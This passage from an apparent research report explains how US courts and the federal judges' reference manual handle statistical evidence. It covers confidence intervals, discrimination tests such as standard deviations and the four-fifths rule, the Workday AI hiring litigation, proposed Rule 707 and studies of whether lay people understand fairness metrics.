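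Some scientists have called for researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant." Kaye and Stern keep the term but suggest that confidence intervals may be more useful, because they direct attention to how large an effect is and how precisely the study measured it. But courts misread confidence intervals too.

### Correcting the manual's own mistake

The 95% confidence interval for the value of Nixon's papers was $36 million to $44 million. People often take this to mean that there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, or that 95% of new estimates would fall within it if the appraisers kept drawing new samples.

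This assumption leaves out the chance error in the first estimate. If that estimate was too high, the interval around it is too high, and new estimates will fall outside it more often. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error √2 times that of a single estimate. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the first estimate, which is only 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, standard errors of the difference. If the estimates are normally distributed, the interval will therefore contain about 83% of new estimates on average. The guide cites a simulation study in which 95% intervals contained an average of 83.4% of later estimates.

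The previous edition of the manual helped spread this mistake. Its epidemiology guide described a 95% confidence interval as the range that would contain the results of new studies 95% of the time. A federal court in North Carolina quoted this definition in *Rhyne v. U.S. Steel* (2020). In a footnote, Kaye and Stern say that the passage "may inadvertently convey the incorrect impression" and explain why it is wrong. An appeals court had already made the same error in *Turpin v. Merrell Dow* in 1992, two years before the manual's first edition.

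Kaye and Stern also correct a court that thought a confidence interval could account for bias. In *Brock v. Merrell Dow* (1989), another suit over Bendectin, the court was concerned that mothers of children with birth defects might be more likely to remember taking the drug, but it said that the confidence interval allowed for this. A confidence interval reflects only sampling error. If researchers had interviewed every mother in the country, there would have been no sampling error, but any difference in memory would have distorted the comparison just as much.

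The fourth edition has not removed the mistake everywhere. Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals*, by the litigation lawyer Nathan Schachtman, compares the chapters:

| Chapter | Treatment of confidence intervals |
|---|---|
| Statistics | Correct, and names courts that were wrong |
| Epidemiology, main text | Now warns against reading 95% as the probability that the interval contains the true value |
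| Epidemiology, glossary | Keeps the old definition, which refers to one interval where it should refer to many |
| How Science Works | Says a repeated study's result would fall within the range |
| Regression | "Loosely speaking", treats the interval as having a set probability of containing the true value |

Schachtman is a combative critic who accuses some of the epidemiology authors of favouring plaintiffs, but he quotes the passages with page numbers. He blames a lack of editing across chapters, which is plausible because the chapters have separate authors.

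The glossary's error is one missing plural, and a reader could easily take it the right way. The regression chapter's loose wording matters more because experts in discrimination cases rely on regression, and a judge may read that chapter without the statistics one. It will often do little harm, though, because with a large random sample and little other information, a Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same range, and that range can have a 95% probability of containing the true value. The loose reading is more dangerous when a study is small or biased, or when other evidence points strongly the other way.

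### Regression and artificial intelligence

Daniel Rubinfeld, an economist, wrote the regression guide in the earlier editions. He wrote the fourth edition's guide with David Card, a labour economist and Nobel laureate. Their *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* is 104 pages long, compared with 56 for Rubinfeld's chapter in the third edition (Federal Judicial Center, 2011). As the new title indicates, it also covers methods more advanced than ordinary regression.

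Kaye and Stern explain the basics of regression using data on 238 young men in Kansas. The regression line rises by $5,700 for each extra year of education, giving an estimated average income of $35,600 for men with 12 years of schooling and $58,400 for those with 16. They caution that the slope doesn't show how much a year of education raises income, because men who went to college also tend to come from richer families.

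In a discrimination case, experts may disagree about whether a model should include covariates such as skill, or a job grade that reflects the employer's past discrimination. The guide says that the court or jury must decide which model, if any, suits the case. This can leave a judge with nothing to rely on, as in *Presseisen v. Swarthmore College* (1977), where the judge found that each side had done a superb job of attacking the other's regression but a mediocre job of defending its own.

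The fourth edition's new *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, by James Baker and Laurie Hobart, is about 80 pages long. Kaye and Stern refer readers to it for a general discussion of AI and its implications for society. That discussion could well include biased algorithms, but their description doesn't establish that the guide defines fairness measures such as demographic parity or equalized odds. The regression guide's title and Kaye and Stern's references to it don't indicate that it covers these measures either.

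Kaye and Stern's own section on machine learning does not cover algorithmic fairness. It tells judges to ask about three things:

- **Data quality.** Researchers testing software to diagnose autism left out the borderline cases. The software became less accurate when they used data that included them.
- **Robustness.** A formula can fit last year's students almost perfectly and still predict next year's grades badly. Developers should therefore test it on data from another source and keep checking it over time.
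- **Opacity.** Some programs for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest scans learned from data in which the healthy patients were children. They were partly detecting childhood, and their users could not easily tell.

These are useful questions to ask about hiring software. The COVID example is especially relevant because a program meant to assess skill could similarly learn to detect an applicant's sex. But software could pass all three checks and still reject qualified women more often than qualified men. The guide gives only one sentence, in a footnote, to the choice of statistic for measuring a program's accuracy. It calls this "another important topic", though the choice is close to the central issue in algorithmic fairness.

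A judge could piece together some of the missing material from other parts of the guide. It explains selection ratios and the two kinds of error, and its glossary has an entry for "differential validity", which means that a test is more valid for one group than for another. But the guide never mentions that the same decisions can satisfy one fairness measure and violate another.

### The climate chapter

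The fourth edition originally ended with a guide to climate science by Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton. On 29 January 2026, a group of 27 Republican attorneys general asked the Center to withdraw it. Some had also asked lawmakers to investigate the Center and perhaps end its funding, according to E&E News' *Climate science removed from judicial manual after GOP complaints*. On 6 February, the Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in a one-sentence letter that the Center had "omitted" the chapter, as Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports.

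Critics said the manual's climate change chapter "places a thumb on one side of the scale" while climate cases were pending, as quoted in Green Building Law Update's *Climate Change Chapter Omitted from Federal Courts Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2026). Contributors to the manual protested the chapter's removal as a political attack on a nonpartisan work, according to a report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Experts Condemn Partisan Attack on Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*.

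The National Academies at first kept the chapter on their own website. They later took it down too, after President Trump called it biased and fraudulent, according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*. In a statement quoted in Eos' *Climate science has no place in scientific reference manual for judges*, they said they were reviewing how the chapter had been produced, not whether climate science was valid.

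The critics' concern about fairness to litigants was reasonable, because a judge who learns about a disputed question from the judiciary's own manual may be hard to persuade otherwise, and the losing side cannot cross-examine the manual. But that concern applies to every chapter, and judges cannot tell from a one-sentence letter whether the Center found a mistake or gave in to pressure. The chapter had also passed the Academies' review, so removing it makes that review a weaker guarantee for the rest of the manual.

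The dispute did not concern the statistics guide, which remains in the manual. Most of that guide is also less open to this sort of objection, because it teaches questions to ask either side's expert. A future chapter on algorithmic fairness would be harder to defend. If it recommended equal selection rates or equal error rates, it would take a position on an issue that employers and plaintiffs contest in court. It could more safely explain what each measure compares and how the measures conflict.

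### Evidence that judges use it

The Center has spent three decades trying to help judges understand statistics, but there isn't much evidence about whether they have learned anything as a result. In *Ignoring Science Weakens Court Decisions*, the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society that wants the climate chapter restored, calls the manual one of the judiciary's most widely used resources. However, sending judges a copy doesn't show that they have read it.

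At least some judges have read the manual. Schachtman Law praises Chief Judge Nancy Rosenstengel for obviously reading it carefully before writing a 97-page decision about the plaintiffs' expert Martin Wells. This is one lawyer's impression of an unusually thorough judge, and the lawyer approved of the result.

In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), a voting rights case, the Supreme Court's majority quoted the guide's third edition on the point that a statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. The point is correct, and the dissenting justices agreed that some differences might be too trivial to matter legally, but the two sides still disagreed about the case.

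But judges can cite the manual without understanding the statistics. The court in *Rhyne* also quoted a definition from it accurately, though the definition was wrong. Judges rely on the manual because they can't easily check the statistics themselves, so they are unlikely to notice its errors.

Nobody seems to have tested whether reading the guide improves judges' answers, and the surveys and experiments described earlier give only indirect evidence. The manual had existed for seven years when the 2001 studies of state judges and federal magistrate judges appeared, and many of the judges still couldn't explain an error rate or solve the barrel problem. The researchers didn't compare judges who had read the guide with those who hadn't, so the results show only that publishing it was not enough.

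The appendix on Bayes' rule may not help much, because it explains the rule with symbols and percentages. Nearly all the law students and most of the legal professionals in the German DNA experiment failed when given that format. In the appendix's example, the defendant has type A blood, and the other evidence makes it 50% likely that the blood from the crime scene is his. The guide puts this figure and the 42% frequency of type A into the formula and gets 70%.

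The same example would be much easier to follow with counts. In 200 such cases, the blood would be the defendant's in 100, and all 100 samples would be type A. In the other 100 it would be someone else's, and 42 samples would be type A. So 100 of the 142 type A samples, or about 70%, would come from the defendant. Researchers could test this by randomly giving judges the original version, the version with counts, or neither, and then asking them all to solve a new problem.

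## How courts have handled statistical evidence of discrimination

Judges often have to explain their decisions in writing, so past cases show which statistics they have accepted as evidence of discrimination and how they reasoned about them. The Supreme Court adopted its main statistical test in 1977 in a case about jury selection, and applied it to an employer a few months later.

### Jury cases and the standard-deviation test

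In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), Robert Swain, a black man sentenced to death for rape, argued that officials in Talladega County had discriminated in choosing jurors. Black men were 26% of the county's men over 21 but 10% to 15% of its jury panels. The Supreme Court held that underrepresentation of as much as 10 percentage points did not satisfactorily prove purposeful discrimination. Gray's *Statistics and the Law* compares 26% with 16% and puts the probability of such a gap arising by chance at about 1 in 100 million.

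The justices looked at the gap in percentages, which can't show by itself whether chance is a plausible explanation. A shortfall of 10 percentage points could easily be luck among 50 people but is very unlikely to be luck among 600. Twelve years earlier, in *Avery v. Georgia* (1953), the Court had found discrimination when a panel of 60 included no black people, although they made up 5% of the jury list. The probability of that by chance is 0.95 to the 60th power, or 4.6%. So the Court accepted the smaller gap as evidence of discrimination and rejected the larger one, even though luck was a far better explanation for the smaller gap.

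The Court had other reasons for treating *Avery* and *Swain* differently. In *Avery*, officials had printed white people's names on white tickets and black people's names on yellow ones, which made it easy to discriminate. In *Swain*, the jury commissioners testified about how they had compiled the list. The Court probably misjudged the numbers in *Swain*, but Swain might have lost even if the justices had done the calculation.

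Two years later, in *Whitus v. Georgia* (1967), the Court did mention a probability. According to Chance's *P-values*, it put the chance of the result at 6 in a million but added that it did not need this figure to decide the case.

In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican-American convicted of burglary with intent to rape, challenged the way Hidalgo County, Texas, chose its grand jurors. The county's population was 79.1% Mexican-American, but of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years, only 339 (39%) were.

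The U.S. Supreme Court asked what would have happened if officials had drawn these 870 people at random from the population. The expected number of Mexican-Americans is 79.1% of 870, or about 688. The actual number would vary around this from one random draw to another, and the standard deviation measures by how much:

√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The 0.209 is the share of the population that was not Mexican-American. The shortfall was 349 people (688 minus 339), or about 29 standard deviations. The Court wrote that, with samples this large, a social scientist would doubt that a draw was random if the difference exceeded "two or three standard deviations". It put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

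Texas argued that many of the county's Mexican-Americans could not have served because grand jurors had to be literate. In a footnote, the Court counted only people aged 25 and over with some schooling, of whom 65% were Mexican-American. The gap was still about 16 standard deviations. But the justices did not want to rely on the 65%, because it rested on several assumptions that nobody had tested at trial. Calculating the adjusted gap while recognizing its limits was a sensible way to treat a covariate, and more careful than simply accepting or ignoring the adjustment.

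The calculation proved only that the selection was not random. Nobody had claimed it was, since Texas law let commissioners choose people they considered suitable. To decide whether the selection was discriminatory, the Court used a legal rule about who has to prove what. Partida had to show that Mexican-Americans were a distinct group, that they had been substantially underrepresented over a significant period, and that the selection system was open to abuse. The state then had to explain the gap. It called only the judge who had appointed the commissioners, not the commissioners, and it lost by five votes to four.

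The new test may not have changed the result. The Court put the calculation in a footnote, while the main text compared the 40-point gap with gaps it had previously accepted as evidence of discrimination. Those ranged from about 15 to 23 points, all above the 10 points in *Swain*. Gray repeats a belief that statistical significance reached the Court through a law clerk who had once been a physicist. If that is true, the footnote may reflect the clerk's grasp of statistics more than the justices'.

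Lower courts soon used the formula too. In the Fourth Circuit's *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a prisoner wanted the court to consider jury figures for a single year. The judges refused, and noted that the sample for that year was too small to suggest discrimination anyway. The Supreme Court had failed to take sample size into account in *Swain*.

In *Boykins v. Maggio*, a Louisiana case, a court of appeals used the wrong percentage when calculating a shortfall in standard deviations. Black people were 13.9% of the parish, so the judges should have used 86.1%, the share who were not black. They instead used 83%, the share who were white. The error was harmless, since the shortfall is about 1.6 standard deviations either way, but it suggests that the judges were applying the formula without fully understanding why it worked.

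### Choosing the comparison group

The Court applied the test to hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The federal government accused a school district near St. Louis of discriminating against black teachers. Over two school years, the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them black. Whether this was suspicious depended on where the district could have recruited.

| Labour market | Black share of teachers | Expected number among 405 hires | Actual number | Shortfall in standard deviations |
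|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County and the city of St. Louis | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| St. Louis County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

The district argued that including the city's teachers distorted the comparison, because the city ran its own school system and was trying to keep its teaching staff half black. The justices understood the arithmetic, but the case also depended on which labour market was relevant, and the Supreme Court sent it back for the trial court to decide that question.

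Justice Stevens noted in dissent that, according to one of his law clerks, even with the lower figure of 5.7%, there was only about a 5% chance of so large a disparity. The majority had described the same gap as less than two standard deviations. The clerk's answer is right if only a shortage of black teachers counts as an extreme result. If an equally large surplus counts too, the probability is about 8%. A fact-finder who hears "5%" from one expert and "8%" from another may think one of them has made a mistake, when the experts have only answered slightly different questions.

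In later cases, justices declined to treat the test as a fixed cutoff. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), four justices wrote that no particular number of standard deviations decides whether an employee has a case. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a securities fraud case over a cold remedy, the Court held that reports of side effects could matter to investors even if they were not statistically significant.

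### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies adopted a simpler test for employers in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule requires only the impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate.

The hiring software from the start of this reference selected 56 of 100 applicants from group A and 44 of 100 from group B. Its impact ratio was 79%, so it failed the rule. If it had selected one more person from group B, the ratio would have been 80.4% and it would have passed.

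The standard-deviation test gives a different answer. In *Castaneda*, the county's population was treated as a fixed standard, so chance affected only the people summoned. Here chance could have affected both groups' selection rates, so the gap has to be compared with the standard error of the difference between them. Half of all applicants were selected, which gives:

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.071

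The gap of 0.12 is therefore about 1.7 standard errors, with a p-value of about 9%. This is almost exactly the result in *Hazelwood* for the smaller labour market. The table also shows the same software with ten times as many applicants, and an example from the federal judges' guide to statistics of a company with 20,000 applicants of each sex.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap in standard errors |
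|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% and 44% | 79% | Fails | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 56% and 44% | 79% | Fails | 5.4 |
| 20,000 | 52% and 49% | 94% | Passes | 6.0 |

The two tests disagree in the first and last rows because the four-fifths rule ignores the number of applicants, and the standard-deviation test ignores whether the gap is large enough to matter.

The agencies anticipated both problems. Under their guidelines, a smaller gap can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The full guidelines are therefore much more sensible than the 80% cutoff people remember. Courts are also free to depart from the cutoff, which the same four justices in *Watson* called no more than a rule of thumb.

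An employer that fails either test can still win a disparate-impact case under Title VII by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless the employee can point to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less impact. Selection rates are mainly relevant to the first stage of such a case, where the employee tries to show disparate impact, while error rates fit more naturally into the second, where the employer defends the practice, because they measure how well the software identifies qualified people.

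Two Supreme Court decisions limit how employers can respond to a low impact ratio. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, an impact ratio of 68%. The state then promoted a higher share of the black candidates than of the white ones. The Court held that this final result did not excuse the test, because the law protects each person the test excluded. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because the pass rates were far below four-fifths. The Court ruled that discarding them was intentional racial discrimination, because the statistical disparity alone did not give the city a good enough reason to think it would lose a disparate-impact case. An employer that adjusts its software to equalise selection rates may therefore face a claim of intentional discrimination.

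### Death sentences and voting districts

*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) is probably the best-known case in which the Supreme Court rejected a statistical claim of discrimination. Warren McCleskey, a black man, had been sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer. He relied on David Baldus and colleagues' study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. Defendants were sentenced to death in 11% of the cases with white victims and 1% of those with black victims. After the researchers adjusted for 39 non-racial variables, the figure for white victims was still 4.3 times that for black victims.

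The 4.3 was an odds ratio, but the Court took it to mean that defendants whose victims were white were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those whose victims were black, and Gray describes it in much the same way. If a defendant whose victim was black had a 1% chance of a death sentence, multiplying the odds by 4.3 would raise the chance to about 4%, so "4.3 times as likely" would be nearly right. If the chance was 50%, the odds would go from 1 to 1 to 4.3 to 1, which is a chance of 81%. That is only 1.6 times as likely, although the rise of 31 percentage points is much larger than the rise of about 3 points in the first case.

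Justice Powell wrote the majority opinion. According to his biographer John Jeffries, he told a law clerk during the case that his understanding of statistical analysis, and of regression in particular, "ranges from limited to zero". That remark doesn't by itself show that McCleskey lost because Powell didn't understand the evidence.

Powell gave a different reason in the opinion. He assumed that the study was statistically valid, although the trial judge had found serious flaws in it, but held that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided *his* case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The study described hundreds of decisions by prosecutors and juries, each made by different people on different facts. Powell distinguished this from jury selection and employment, where fewer considerations matter and the decision-maker can be asked to explain a pattern. He also worried that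 accepting the claim would lead to similar challenges throughout criminal justice.

A better understanding of regression might have made Powell take the pattern more seriously, but it would not have answered this objection. The main obstacle was legal. Justice Scalia joined the majority against McCleskey even though he told his colleagues in a memo that he believed racial bias affected the decisions of juries and prosecutors, and that he could not honestly say he needed more proof. Powell later told Jeffries that he would change his vote, because he had come to think the death penalty should be abolished.

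*Gill v. Whitford* (2018) was about partisan gerrymandering rather than race or employment, but it is the clearest case of judges discussing whether a measure of fairness can be explained to the public. Wisconsin Democrats argued that Republicans had drawn the state's voting districts to keep themselves in power. In 2012, Republicans won 60 of the 99 seats in the state assembly with 48.6% of the vote. The plaintiffs relied partly on the efficiency gap, which compares how many votes each party "wastes". Wasted votes are those cast for a losing candidate, or for a winner beyond the number needed to win.

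Suppose there are three districts with 100 voters each, and count half the votes as enough to win.

| | Votes for party A | Votes for party B | Wasted by A | Wasted by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| District 2 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| District 3 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 160 | 40 | 110 |

Party B gets most of the votes but only one of the three seats. It wastes 70 more votes than party A, and 70 divided by the 300 votes cast gives an efficiency gap of 23%.

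The arithmetic is much simpler than regression, but at the oral argument in October 2017, Chief Justice Roberts called this kind of evidence "sociological gobbledygook", though he said his educational background might be to blame. He imagined an intelligent person in the street asking why the Democrats had won the case. The Court would have to answer with a formula about wasted votes, and the person would call it "a bunch of baloney". Roberts said the public would suspect that the justices preferred one party, and that this would damage the Court.

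Roberts recited the formula correctly as he said this, so he evidently understood it. He worried that other people would not accept it as a reason. A plaintiff could have replied that the efficiency gap is easy to explain by starting with the districts and the wasted votes instead of the formula, but that would not have explained why fairness requires wasting equal numbers of votes.

The Court decided *Gill* on another ground, holding unanimously that the plaintiffs had not yet shown standing, meaning a personal injury that entitled them to sue. The efficiency gap measures how a whole map affects the parties, but a voter's injury depends on the voter's own district. A year later, in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Court ruled five to four that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering, because the Constitution provides no manageable standard for how much partisanship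 is too much.

In both *McCleskey* and *Gill*, the plaintiffs had a statistic about a group, but the law required proof about an individual. This problem need not arise in a disparate-impact case, because the claim itself concerns a practice's effect on a group. If a fairness measure for hiring software captures something relevant under the statute, courts are therefore more likely to accept it than they were to accept the Baldus study or the efficiency gap.

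### What written opinions leave out

These cases are famous partly because the Court treated the numbers in a striking way, so we can't tell from them how often judges misunderstand statistics. Many discrimination suits settle, and these may include those with the strongest statistics. Trial judges decide many others without discussing the evidence in detail. The Supreme Court also tends to hear disputes where the law is unclear, which makes legal reasons for rejecting a statistic look more common than they are in ordinary cases.

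Opinions are also a poor test of what judges have understood, because judges write them to justify decisions and law clerks often do much of the drafting. If Powell's remark had stayed private, nobody could have learned from *McCleskey* that he felt lost. A judge may also give a legal reason for rejecting evidence because it is easier to defend than a statistical one.

A fairer estimate would need a random sample of trial court rulings on discrimination statistics. Statisticians could check the rulings for errors without knowing which side won. Even this would cover only judges. Jurors don't give reasons for their verdicts, so court records rarely show how they understood the statistics they heard.

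### Disparate impact and the Workday case

Since 2025, the federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact, the legal theory for which selection rates matter most. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC's guidance on assessing the impact of hiring algorithms under Title VII has been deleted. In September 2025, the agency told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes it funds.

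An executive order can't repeal a statute, so disparate impact is still part of Title VII and workers can still sue over it. But they must now usually do so without the government's investigators, statisticians or money. The four-fifths rule also matters much less in practice, because it was always mainly a guide to when the agencies would act.

The most important private case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal district court for Northern California. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023. Workday argued that it was not the employer, but the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen explains.

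In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join the age claim. She wrote that the critical issue was whether the system "has a disparate impact on applicants over forty" (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). She did not decide whether it did. At this stage, she considered only whether Mobley had made substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

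The 2026 rulings were also about the law. In March, Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, although two federal appeals courts have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). She relied partly on the EEOC's longstanding reading of the statute, even though the agency had been ordered to abandon disparate-impact enforcement. In June, she allowed claims under California law and a disability claim to proceed, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The disability claim alleges that the software penalises people for things associated with illness, such as gaps in employment. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

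The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data they need to calculate a selection rate. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a magistrate judge's order of 29 May 2026 in the case in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday has tested its software for bias and says so publicly, but the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege covers the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected them in order to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from them. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce reports on the demographics of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools itself.

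A judge or jury may therefore never see the most useful statistics about the software, even if an expert could have explained them well. The order also gives companies a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim, and to refuse to certify nationwide classes for the other claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. It also says that the three features at issue were built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

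If Workday is right, a single selection rate for all applicants could mislead in the same way as the overall admission rates at the university where most women applied to the harder college. Older applicants might apply more often to employers that reject nearly everyone. Pooling applicants can also hide discrimination. Sellers mentions Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass an audit overall while systematically screening out black applicants.

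Both traditional tests also have limits in this case. The agencies' guidelines do not cover age, so the four-fifths rule does not directly apply to the age claim. Workday says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants. With that many, even a trivial gap would be statistically significant, so the court would have to decide for itself how large a gap matters.

### Proposed Rule 707

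Courts may also receive the output of AI as evidence, which raises the problem of whom to cross-examine. If an expert relies on a program, the judge can examine the program's reliability under Rule 702. But a party might offer the output through a technician who only ran the program. The federal judiciary's rule-makers proposed a new Rule 707 to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 this way. The original wording, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would require "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same testimony from a witness would have to meet them.

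The public could comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors and other parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always be required.

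The committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. Under the new draft, the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to notify the other side. In exceptional cases, other proof would be enough, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The explanatory note suggests asking whether the training data represent the people in the case, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. It also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

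Neither the draft nor the questions about machine learning in the federal judges' guide require separate error rates for each group, so a judge would have to ask for them.

Rule 707 would also have a limited role in a case like *Mobley*, where the plaintiffs are challenging the software's scores. An expert who testified about selection rates would already be subject to Rule 702. Rule 707 would matter more if an employer offered a score, without an expert, as proof that a rejected applicant was less qualified.

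On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to send the new draft out for comment. The committee that oversees it agreed in June to leave the rule for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. LexVisio (2026) reports that the rule-makers scheduled a small conference with technical experts for 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, even if officials revive the project.

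## Studies of whether lay people understand fairness measures

Most of the discrimination cases courts have decided involved selection rates, so they show little about how well judges or jurors would understand equal opportunity or equalized odds. The best evidence so far comes from computer scientists who have studied how members of the public respond to these measures. Some gave people a fairness rule and tested whether they could apply it. Others asked people which measure they would choose, which is a poor test of understanding but shows what they expect of a fair system.

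### Applying a fairness rule

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) ran two online surveys of US adults for *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*. The first, in August 2019, had 147 participants who roughly matched the US population in ethnicity and education. Each participant read about a manager hiring staff, a manager giving awards to employees, or a teacher giving lollipops for art projects, along with a rule for making the decision fairly. The rule was demographic parity, though the survey didn't use that name. In the hiring version, women's and men's shares of the job offers had to equal their shares of the applicants.

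Participants then answered nine questions. Some needed only arithmetic, such as how many women must receive offers if 100 men and 200 women apply and 10 men receive offers (the answer is 20). Others were about less obvious consequences, such as whether the rule always allows the manager to hire only the most qualified applicants. It doesn't, because if all the best applicants are men, some women must still receive offers. In the last three questions, participants saw six applicants and judged whether a particular set of offers obeyed the rule.

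The average score was 6.2 out of 9, and it made no difference whether the story was about jobs, awards or lollipops. Someone who guessed every time would average only 2.2 points less, because seven of the questions had two possible answers and the other two had four.

The second survey, in early 2020, had 349 participants and used only the hiring story. In it, an outside firm follows all the applicants for a year, including those the company rejected, and finds out which were qualified. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four rules and this time added pictures of the applicants to the explanation.

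| Rule | What must be equal for men and women | Questions counted | Internal consistency over all nine questions | Score compared with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of candidates who receive offers | 7 | 0.64 | – |
| Equal opportunity, false positive version | Share of unqualified candidates who receive offers | 7 | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| Equal opportunity, false negative version | Share of qualified candidates who do not receive offers | 4 | 0.39 | −0.11 |
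| Equalized odds | Both of these error rates | 8 | 0.62 | −0.08 |

Participants scored an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing would have scored between 0.38 and 0.50, depending on which questions were counted, so the typical participant did only slightly better than chance. The scores did reflect understanding to some degree, since people who could explain their rule correctly in their own words averaged 0.83. But few people could have used the rule reliably after reading a short written explanation.

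Participants with at least a bachelor's degree scored 0.14 higher than those who had not finished high school, or about one more correct answer for every seven questions. A high school diploma on its own made no difference. About 43% of the participants had a bachelor's degree, compared with 29% of US adults, so a group more typical of US adults would probably have done a little worse.

The false negative version of equal opportunity was the hardest rule, with scores 0.11 lower than for demographic parity. The gaps for the other two rules could have been due to chance by the researchers' strict standard. Several participants wrote that they did not understand why the company would turn down qualified people at all. To apply the rule, they had to imagine the company doing something it shouldn't do, and then consider whether it did so equally often to men and women.

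An expert witness could avoid this difficulty by wording the rule positively, as "qualified men and qualified women should have the same chance of an offer." If the company rejects 20% of the qualified people in each group, it selects the other 80%, so a company that meets the rule under one wording always meets it under the other. Saha and colleagues did not test the positive wording, but it seems likely to be easier to understand. Lawyers may still dispute the wording when the rates are unequal, because a ratio of rejection rates can give a very different impression from a ratio of selection rates.

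### How secure the comparison between rules is

If a test measures a single ability, people who answer one question correctly should tend to answer the others correctly. Researchers call this internal consistency. They usually measure it with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha and hope for at least 0.7. Alpha was 0.71 in the first survey but only 0.38 across all nine questions in the second.

Saha and colleagues responded by dropping the questions that did not fit the rest. They did this separately for each rule, so a participant's score depended on eight questions for equalized odds but only four for the false negative version. If those four were harder than the questions kept for demographic parity, the false negative version would look harder to understand than it is.

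On the other hand, low consistency can be a sign of confusion, because people who are guessing give answers that don't fit together. The false negative version had both the lowest consistency and the lowest scores. That version is probably harder to understand, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 0.11.

About half the participants also admitted that they had not applied only the rule. Of the 348 who answered this question, 174 said they used only the rule, 148 mixed it with their own ideas of fairness, and 26 used only their own ideas. Those who mixed the two scored 0.47 on average, compared with 0.58 for those who kept to the rule. Dislike of the rule does not seem to be the reason people ignored it, since those who ignored it disliked it slightly less than the others did. They were also worse at explaining it. Saha and colleagues conclude that people fall back on their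 own ideas when they don't understand a rule. If jurors do the same, a juror who departs from the judge's instructions on discrimination may have misunderstood them rather than chosen to defy them, and a firmer instruction would not help.

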